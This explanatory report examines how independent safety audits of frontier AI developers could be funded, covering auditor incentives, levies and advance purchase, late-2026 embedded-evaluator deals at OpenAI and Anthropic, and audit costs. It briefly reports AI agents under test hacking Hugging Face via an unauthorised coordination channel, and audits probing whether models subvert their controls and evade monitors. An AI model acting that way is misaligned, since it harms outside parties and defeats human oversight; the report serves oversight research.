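# How to pay for independent safety audits of frontier AI: shared funds, levies and pooled advance purchase

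## What an AI safety audit is and why it matters who pays

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In a third-party audit, an outside body checks a developer's safety claims, systems and working practices using non-public information. Donors and the audited companies pay for most of this work today, though some auditors decline the companies' money. Alternatively, developers could contribute to a shared fund that chooses the auditors, governments could make those contributions compulsory, or buyers could order audits in bulk and in advance, as governments have done with vaccines. Any such arrangement should be judged by whether auditors remain free to report bad news and whether the money produces more audits or only more expensive ones.

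### What auditors examine

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, say an auditor should verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. These standards may come from the law, industry practice or the company's own policies. Without outside standards, a company that promises very little could pass easily. Fortune (2026) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, launched a nonprofit institute, AVERI, alongside the paper to press for such audits. Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models, so they know the work first-hand but also stand to gain if there is more of it.

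An audit is broader than a model evaluation. In an evaluation, the tester sets a model tasks, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw, and scores the results. (Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more loosely, for any measurement of a model or of the organisation behind it.) An auditor runs evaluations too, but also asks what else the company has built, where its computing hardware is and what it is running, who can approve a release, and whether staff follow the written rules. Auditors assess the risks of misuse by criminals or states, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

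The wider scope guards against what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, a finding that is correct about the part examined but misleading about the company. A tester may find the public chatbot well controlled while staff use an internal model with broader permissions that nobody outside has seen. An engineer may connect a new tool or relax a filter the week after the test. Or the public service may have excellent defences while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are stored on a poorly protected server. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without those defences.

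How far an auditor can rule out such errors depends on time and access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much they can rely on an audit.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What can still escape | Feasible when (estimate of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | Already; early pilots done |
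| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial view of model internals, sample logs, safety documentation, interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; breaches of policy in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and training data, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
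| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody foresaw | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It cites an early example of AAL-1, METR's review of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR examined the company's method, test results and descriptions of safeguards. It did not look for hidden systems, and an AAL-1 auditor could hardly do so, because it takes most of the company's statements at face value. An AAL-2 auditor still assumes that nobody is actively lying.

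The levels also include rules about money. At AAL-1, the auditor only has to disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, the auditor's revenue should come from a range of clients, and staff who move between developer and auditor should observe a cooling-off period. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. An audit paid for by the developer therefore cannot reach AAL-3, however much access the auditor has.

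### Why an auditor might go easy

In financial auditing, the audited company usually chooses its auditor and pays the fee, an arrangement called auditee-pays. Suppose an auditor expects future fees F from a client, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing that client by d. Suppose also that an over-lenient report has a chance q of coming to light, in which case the auditor would lose R in reputation and lawsuits. The auditor is better off being lenient whenever the expected loss of fees, dF, is larger than the expected loss from being found out, qR.

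The bias can affect even honest auditors, because it can work without their noticing it. The first standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation bodies, forbids fees that depend on the verdict. This removes an incentive from the current contract but does not help much, because it does not change d, the fear of losing the next one. A fund that assigns auditors reduces d directly. Legal liability raises R, and a body that inspects the auditors' work raises q. Without such a body, q is probably low in frontier AI, because the disasters that would expose a bad audit are rare and may come years later.

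Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. Andersen therefore had a financial reason to keep Enron happy, and its auditors had to judge arrangements that its consultants had helped design. If an independent fund had paid the audit fee, Andersen would still have received more than half of that money from Enron for consulting. Changing who pays for audits therefore also requires a rule against auditors selling other services to the same client. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the scandal, limited such sales in the United States. But clients still pay for their own audits, and official inspectors have continued to find careless,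 box-ticking work.

Credit ratings before 2008 show the same pressure without any consulting business on the scale of Andersen's. Banks bundled home loans into bonds and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate them, while the investors who relied on the ratings paid nothing for them. A bank that disliked one agency's preliminary view could take the bond to another, and a few banks brought in a large share of the business, so an agency with doubts had a commercial reason to keep them quiet. The agencies gave their top rating to large quantities of bonds that later lost much of their value as borrowers defaulted. Poor models and optimism about house prices also contributed, so the method of payment does not explain the whole failure.

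AI auditing starts with even fewer clients. Rules in other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that served only frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay under 15 percent, and ten to keep each at 10 percent. Brundage and colleagues name seven developers in their comparison of company safety policies, so a specialist firm would have to win all seven to meet the looser limit. They suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or auditors with other lines of work. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* pointed out that many assessors are also small, which makes losing one contract more frightening.

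Auditors depend on developers for access as well as money. Developers decide who gets access, usually through separately negotiated contracts such as those OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An auditor who takes no fee can still fear losing access to the next model. A fund that pays the auditor but lets the developer control access addresses little besides F.

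### Why auditors do not appear on demand

Even a wholly independent payer with a large budget could not simply buy audits, because an auditor has to spend a good deal before completing its first one and would lose most of that money if no orders followed. The work requires specialists in machine learning, cyberattack, biological weapons and corporate governance, and few people combine these skills. Developers will not open unreleased models and confidential safety files to a firm that cannot protect them, so the auditor also needs secure devices, isolated computing environments and staff who know how to use them.

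Audit tools also go out of date quickly. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) describes systems that are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, which gives an auditor little time to recover the cost of a new test. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) bases a game-theory model on the same difficulty, which may require governments to encourage a range of potential auditors to invest in new tools and approaches.

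Product safety offers a hopeful precedent. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, puts its mark on about 22 billion products a year, and Brundage and colleagues infer from such laboratories that enough demand eventually produces qualified testers. The difficulty is that product testers took many decades to build up their standards, whereas under the paper's definition a model is frontier only while it is within a year of the best.

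Demand for audits is weaker than their value would justify. An audit might cost $1 million and be worth $20,000 to each of a hundred companies that use the model. Together they would gain $2 million, but none of them will spend $1 million to gain $20,000, and each would rather read the findings after somebody else has paid, which economists call free-riding. The developer gains something from a good report, but much of the benefit goes to users, investors, members of the public whom an accident might harm, and even rival developers, whose business would suffer from another company's disaster. A developer that pays for a strict audit may also fall behind competitors that pay for none.

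Extra money alone does not fix the shortage either. If the number of qualified teams is fixed for the coming year, doubling the budget will mostly raise fees and lead teams to poach one another's staff. Audit capacity, the number of audits of a given depth that qualified auditors can complete in a year, grows only when somebody trains new people. Ordering more audits than auditors can handle may do harm, because it gives them a reason to do shallow work. Some auditors may refuse the riskiest models at any ordinary fee, because a single lawsuit could cost them far more than they earned. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose carefully limited legal protection for auditors who work in good faith.

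### Who could pay

Brundage and colleagues list the possible payers in an appendix on alternatives to having the audited company pay. Their comments are mainly about independence. The remarks below on supply and free-riding follow from the two problems just described.

- Developers can pay directly, as they often do now. They have the money and the most immediate need, and the auditor depends on them.
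- Donors have no obvious interest in a lenient verdict. But a grant ends, and its size follows the donor's priorities more than the number of models that need checking.
- Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, which is why the paper considers them natural employers of auditors. They can play that part only where they agree to cover harm from AI, and some have begun to exclude it.
- Regulators could run a pool of money and pay auditors out of it, which separates the fee from the developer's goodwill.
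- Enterprise customers in regulated or high-stakes fields, a hospital group for example, want to know the truth about a model they will rely on. They are also the people most tempted to free-ride.
- An industry-wide levy removes that temptation by obliging every company to contribute. Either an industry body or an independent one could administer it, and the choice matters, because developers who control the fund together could favour lenient auditors together.

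These can be combined, and the paper recommends none of them. It says that evidence on the alternatives is limited, and the one exception it cites is a field experiment on how pollution auditors in India were paid. It also says that even a small levy could support a substantial expansion of auditing in some cases, but offers no calculation. It aimed for progress towards new payment models by the end of 2026. In October of that year, how to fund outside evaluators was still an open question, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

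### Ways to promise a purchase

Who pays for an audit mainly affects the auditor's independence, while the supply of audits depends more on what the payer promises and when. In a pooled fund, several payers contribute money to a separate body that chooses and pays the auditors. If the contributions are compulsory and set by a formula, they are a levy. With or without a levy, a fund could buy audits as they become available, or it could make an advance market commitment, which is a binding promise, made before the supply exists, to buy a stated quantity at a stated price. An auditor can hire staff on the strength of such a promise, and perhaps borrow against it.

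Some promises are more binding than others. In a committed purchase, the buyer must take and pay for a set number of units. For example, a household might sign up in January for a box of vegetables every week of the summer. The farmer can then plant accordingly, and the household must pay even if it no longer wants the vegetables.

An optional purchase gives the buyer, for a fee, the right to take units later or decline them. Someone who pays a landlord $200 to hold a flat until the end of the month, at an agreed rent, has bought an option. The landlord keeps the $200 whatever happens but cannot count on a tenant. An auditor who sold such an option could afford to keep a place open in the calendar but, unless the fee were large, could not afford to hire a team.

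A price-based opt-out lets a committed buyer withdraw if the price rises above an agreed ceiling. Suppose twenty friends agree to hire a coach for $1,000, or $50 each, and anyone may withdraw if the share rises above $60. If fuel costs push the price up to $1,250, the share becomes $62.50 and all twenty may withdraw. If five do, the other fifteen would owe about $83 each, and more will probably withdraw. The clause protects buyers from large price increases, but the seller can lose orders just when its costs have risen.

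## How OpenAI's and Anthropic's outside auditors are paid in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to let outside auditors work inside their offices. METR and Transluce, two of the nonprofits involved, take no fee for this kind of work, although they get free use of the companies' models. Anthropic also has a much larger arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each side expects to invest at least $1 billion. The auditors' freedom to publish also varies widely, and those that refuse a fee do not always have more of it.

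### The pledges to let auditors in

Until then, most outside testers worked remotely on models the company sent them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that METR, Apollo Research and others had tested early versions of its o3 model. OpenAI reported their findings in its own safety documents "where possible and relevant".

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, using an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigate. They spent six days on the premises, according to beSpacific's repost of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look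 independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI had at first allowed only two days. The investigators had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called on the industry to slow down. His first step was to bring in embedded evaluators, outside auditors who work inside a developer for weeks or months with nearly the same access as staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge the same day, promising evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

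Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six technology companies. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The Accord commits companies to less than Altman had promised, because a company could hire an auditor for one narrow task and claim to have complied. With the employee-like access Altman promised, the auditor could find out what else needed checking. When OpenAI announced its first agreements with auditors in November, it said the agreements supported its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, noticed that the announcement left out Altman's pledge and took this as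 a sign of retreat.

The companies and their auditors spent the weeks in between arguing over terms. OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, one of which would give a company time to fix problems before an auditor made them public, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such a delay can be sensible, since a report on an unrepaired security flaw would also help attackers, but it needs a time limit. Both companies had sought considerable control over what outsiders could publish to protect their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

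### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Each agreement covers a separate task, and none covers the whole company.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people in charge of them, is sending six people for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to the company's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will check four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

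Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. A stricter rule covers what employees tell Apollo. If an engineer said that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, perhaps from system logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm it and Apollo could not establish it independently, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not disclose the shutdown.

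METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. METR may set its own priorities within the agreed access, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. They have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but haven't agreed on what it should include. A METR employee and a Redwood employee had already spent three weeks attacking those systems, and METR reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities.

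*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, gives the clearest account of payment. Transluce will make a six-week visit, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating by models. Neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace. Transluce will control the text of its report and disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

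Even so, OpenAI approves the visiting staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish anything about such models. The public would therefore not see its findings about a model like the one described in Section 1, which had broad permissions and which no outsider had seen. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes to it. The committee oversees the company independently of its managers but is still part of OpenAI's governance.

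Goodfire makes tools for examining how AI models work internally. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. They will share their findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, though they will publish some of them. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A firm that helps to repair a training run is badly placed to judge it afterwards, as Andersen was at Enron.

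It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo Research or Goodfire a fee. According to a summary by the marketing company Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensated outside testers in 2025 with money or subsidised computing, never on terms that depended on the results. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving its charitable sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a business whose charter commits it to a public purpose. Apollo promotes a monitoring product called Watcher on its website, so it may come to have its own customers, possibly including developers.

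Free computing can be worth a lot. Developers charge for model use by the token, a short piece of text, and ITPro reported that OpenAI's researchers use around $600 of tokens a day, with some using more than $7,000. If Apollo's six people each used $600 of tokens a day for 85 working days, the total would be about $300,000. At $7,000 a day, it would be about $3.6 million. An auditor gains little from tokens it can use only for the audit. But METR says it uses the access and tokens developers give it for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and it would have to replace them if a developer cut them off.

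### The dispute over access

Most of the criticism in November concerned access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four auditors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee outside the approved group approaches Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might well deter someone with a complaint about a manager from speaking up.

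Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, argued that auditors need an employee's access and cannot do their job if the company hires them for one specific task. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI had accused the three of improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. Other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an auditor, whether or not the accusation was fair.

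OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects its relationships with auditors to deepen. Auditors can ask to meet employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods, both of which Brundage and colleagues recommend. Some caution about access is also reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems, although METR believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

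Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, went further and argued that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over so much of what the auditors examine. This criticism fairly describes the Transluce agreement, even though Transluce takes no money. A shared fund that paid Transluce's costs would therefore leave nearly all of those restrictions in place.

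Mowshowitz's most serious complaint is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. That check is central to Brundage and colleagues' definition of an audit. The OpenAI agreements look closest in length and scope to AAL-1, the lowest of the four levels Brundage and colleagues set out, though the auditors will see some material that outsiders rarely see, such as records of models' reasoning.

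### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic has given METR much more freedom. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, Reuters reported in October. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic worries that the design could leak because auditors may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. For similar reasons, the six work apart from their METR colleagues, and even those on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work.

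METR may publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can insist on redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. METR's contract gives it better terms than Transluce's contract with OpenAI, though neither auditor charges a fee.

METR's arrangement is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Auditors in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider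 giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the company's requirements for auditors, who should own no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic compares them to the government examiners who work inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and decides which tier each auditor belongs to.

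The partnership with Accenture is much larger. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which will include testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, or at least $200 million a year each if spread evenly. An expectation is weaker than a contract, and it is unclear how much of Anthropic's share would go to Accenture as fees. But the prospect of several years' spending gives a firm a reason to hire and train auditors, which a single fee does not.

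The size of the deal also creates a problem for independence. Accenture makes its money by helping businesses and governments use AI. If much of that business involves Anthropic's models, a harsh report could hurt Accenture's sales as well as its relationship with Anthropic. Accenture has many other clients, so Anthropic might supply only a small share of its income. Its independence is better judged by its total earnings from work connected with Anthropic than by the audit fee, which may be a minor part of them. Anthropic wrote in September that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

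| Auditor and developer | Work agreed | Payment and support | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; whether models subvert controls | Fee unclear; OpenAI supplies tools and computing | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | No fee under METR's policy; it accepts access and tokens | Allowed after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
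| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Own report, but nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI may request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Fee unclear | Some findings; mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access close to that of staff | No fee under METR's policy; Anthropic supplies hardware and offices | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
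| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of the August risk report | Fee unclear | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Tests of models and safeguards | Each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years | More limited than METR's |

### Donors and their critics

METR accepts no compensation for assessing risks from frontier AI, and this policy appears to cover its Hugging Face investigation too. It therefore relies on donors to pay its staff. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It had also received support in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a programme in which philanthropists jointly fund large projects. Donors may spread their commitments over several years, so the $71 million is not a measure of annual income. The sum is still large for a nonprofit auditor, and it means METR could lose a developer's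 goodwill without immediately having to lay off staff.

Donations also influence which risks auditors examine. METR plans to spend the new money on studying how well AI systems act on their own, how much they speed up AI research, whether monitoring works and why incidents happen. Brundage and colleagues say an audit should also cover emotional dependence on chatbots, but that is not among the projects METR named. Transluce works on manipulation and child safety, so the field as a whole covers more risks than METR's programme does. Still, a developer that relies on free audits gets only the audits donors choose to fund. Commercial auditors may also struggle to compete with nonprofits that don't charge, which would make the supply of audits depend even more on donors.

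*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that money from donors does not make an auditor independent. The paper examines the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum and traces their connections to AI companies and charities. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that support the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. One METR board member, for example, was formerly its chief operating officer and a founding adviser to Transluce. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good and has long taken an interest in catastrophic risks from AI.

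Suppose a donor gives an auditor $20 million a year and owns $2 billion of a developer's shares. A report that reduced the value of the shares by 1 percent would cost the donor $20 million, as much as the annual grant. An auditor who knew about the shares might soften a report without being asked, and outsiders who knew about them would have reason to wonder whether it had.

Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust METR's assessment materially less. He expects that most people would be suspicious of the same pattern of ownership and donations in the oil, tobacco or drug industries. He argues that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and that public trust depends on how it looks from outside, even if some donors have given their shares to charity and some former employees have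 sold theirs.

Bak-Coleman makes a good argument about trust, but he does not show that any report was biased or point to a finding that METR or Transluce softened. One of his tobacco examples is a foundation funded by the cigarette maker Philip Morris, which is a closer tie than a donor's shares in an AI company. He also used AI extensively to map the connections and asks readers to report mistakes. METR has published unwelcome findings about both companies, including new weaknesses in the systems that monitor their AI agents. That counts in its favour, although nobody can tell from the published reports what a different auditor would have added.

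Critics also disagree about which way the auditors are biased. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluation groups too close to the leading companies. Others criticize the groups' links to effective altruism because they think its supporters exaggerate the danger. Both complaints could be true of the same auditor, since it could exaggerate catastrophic risks to please its donors while going easy on a company whose access it needs.

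Curi also reports closer personal ties. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. METR has also said that it takes no funding from frontier developers. People in the industry add that the field has always been small and that former employees know best how to test these models. They are probably right about the expertise, and a ban on hiring from developers would make a shortage of auditors worse. Disclosure and cooling-off periods would do less harm, but a waiting period doesn't remove a conflict of interest created by a marriage, so in that case the auditor would have to assign someone else.

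### What changes when auditors refuse the fee

When an auditor refuses payment from a developer, F, the future fees in section 1's comparison, falls to zero for that client. The developer also cannot reward a favourable report with a larger contract. METR and Transluce meet the AAL-3 rule on who pays, though free computing is a partial exception.

But a developer can still threaten the income of an auditor it doesn't pay. Suppose a nonprofit auditor receives $20 million a year in grants, half of it from donors who value its access to unreleased models. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing that access by 20 percentage points, the auditor's expected loss is $2 million a year. An auditor with a $10 million contract from the developer and the same added risk of losing it would have the same expected loss. The nonprofit may care less about money, but it probably cares more about access,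 because it could not do the work without it.

Access to several developers would reduce this pressure. If OpenAI shut METR out, METR could still work at Anthropic, and its donors might stay. Long grants would also help, because a donor who has committed money for three years cannot easily withdraw it if a chief executive complains. Neither would help if an auditor's staff hope to work for the company they are assessing, since developers can offer well-paid jobs to people with these skills whether or not they have ever paid for an audit.

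The AI Evaluator Forum set out what it considers the least that developers should accept in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories. Some of them work for METR and Transluce, so the letter is partly a statement by auditors about how others should treat them. It has five conditions:

1. Auditors should have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings.
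2. Each developer should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree in public.
3. Auditors should be free to describe their methods, findings and access, and to speak to the company's board. Redactions should have a time limit and protect only specific interests, such as privacy and security.
4. Developers should not retaliate over unwelcome findings, and auditors should have funding that would survive such a dispute.
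5. Auditors should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

The first condition, like the Forum's earlier standard, still lets a developer pay its auditor and switch to a more agreeable one the next year. The fourth condition addresses that risk, because an auditor with secure funding could afford to lose the client. The letter does not specify where the money should come from.

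OpenAI's agreements fall well short of the fifth condition. They come somewhat closer to meeting the third, since Apollo and Transluce may both describe the limits on their work. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer on both conditions, but SecureBio still needs permission to publish. All of this is voluntary, including the Accord, and only legislation could force a developer to admit an auditor it disliked.

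## How many audits can be done, and what one costs

Outside auditors can probably complete about ten long assessments inside frontier developers each year, along with thirty or more short tests of individual models. A long assessment costs roughly $3 million if the auditors have work all year, and nearly twice that if they do only one that year. These are rough estimates. The counts come mostly from auditors' own records and announcements, but the costs are based on assumed salaries and prices.

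### How much auditors do now

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated list of its model evaluations. METR published nine reports in 2025, six on work with the developer and three on Chinese models that it tested without the developers' involvement. It had published only two more by 20 November 2026, but it had also taken on two larger exercises that examined whole companies.

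For the first of these, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and information about how it used and monitored them, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what could be made public, and then wrote a joint public report. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically. A periodic schedule frees the auditors from launch deadlines and lets them use the same methods for several companies.

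The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, assessed 30 models in two years, or about 15 a year. The count of 30 comes from *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper that Google supported. The institute's American equivalent also tests models before release, but in 2025 its mandate shifted towards national security, including flaws in foreign AI systems.

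Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists two assessments dated 5 February 2026, one of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and one of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, though Apollo declined to provide a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. When two developers launch models on the same day, an auditor needs enough staff for both, even though some of them may have little to do in a quieter month. A yearly total therefore overstates how many models auditors can handle at the busiest times.

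Together, METR, Apollo and the British institute probably test around thirty models a year, and some commercial firms, such as the cybersecurity specialist Irregular, do additional tests. Auditors often test the same models, so the number of different models tested is smaller.

Many of these tests are very short. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time testers can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design new tests or repeat ones that failed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most model evaluations. Following the code would make the tests better, but in a working year of 48 weeks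 a team could test only 12 models, instead of the 48 it could test at one week each.

Assessments inside a developer take even longer. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, a total of two person-years of work. Transluce's first visit will last six weeks, and it hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

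In a project separate from the work of its six embedded evaluators, METR studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It used employee interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR concluded that Anthropic had made about as much progress on standard tests in the past year as in the previous two. If development keeps accelerating, audits will go out of date sooner and auditors will have to do more of them.

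That makes five long assessments under way or recently finished in the autumn of 2026: three at OpenAI (by Apollo, METR and Transluce) and two by METR at Anthropic. This count leaves out SecureBio's review of a single chapter and Goodfire's work for OpenAI's own researchers. If each team can do two assessments a year, including preparation and writing up, together they can do about ten. If all the teams are as large as Apollo's, they employ about 30 auditors.

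The auditors' total headcount would be a poor substitute for this estimate. Apollo Research lists people in operations, governance and product development as well as science, and its new Washington office will work on policy, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). Accenture has a huge workforce, but it is unclear how many of them could do this kind of audit.

Ten a year is well short of full coverage. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk, and compare seven developers. Doing one long assessment of each risk at each developer once a year would mean 28 assessments, which would take 14 teams, or 84 auditors. Even that may be too few. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess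 AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He does not say how many auditors would be enough.

### What one audit costs

The table gives an illustrative budget for a team of six that makes two four-month visits a year, each similar to Apollo's at OpenAI. The computing figure is the lower of the two estimates in Section 2, and the other amounts are assumptions.

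| Item | Assumption | Cost | When the auditor pays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Six people at $400,000 each, including taxes and benefits | $2.4 million | Every year |
| Support staff | Four people in security, law and management at $250,000 each | $1.0 million | Every year |
| Secure facilities | Offices, devices and isolated computers | $0.6 million | Every year |
| Test development | New tests, and people to attempt the same tasks for comparison | $1.0 million | Every year |
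| Computing | Six people using $600 of tokens a day for 85 days | $0.3 million | For each audit |
| Outside specialists | Short contracts, for example with a virologist | $0.1 million | For each audit |
| Other expenses | Travel, legal review and publication | $0.1 million | For each audit |

The first four items are fixed costs. They come to $5 million a year, and the auditor must pay them even if no developer lets the team in. The other three are the added cost of one more audit, $0.5 million. If the team does *n* audits in a year, the average cost in millions of dollars is:

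5/*n* + 0.5
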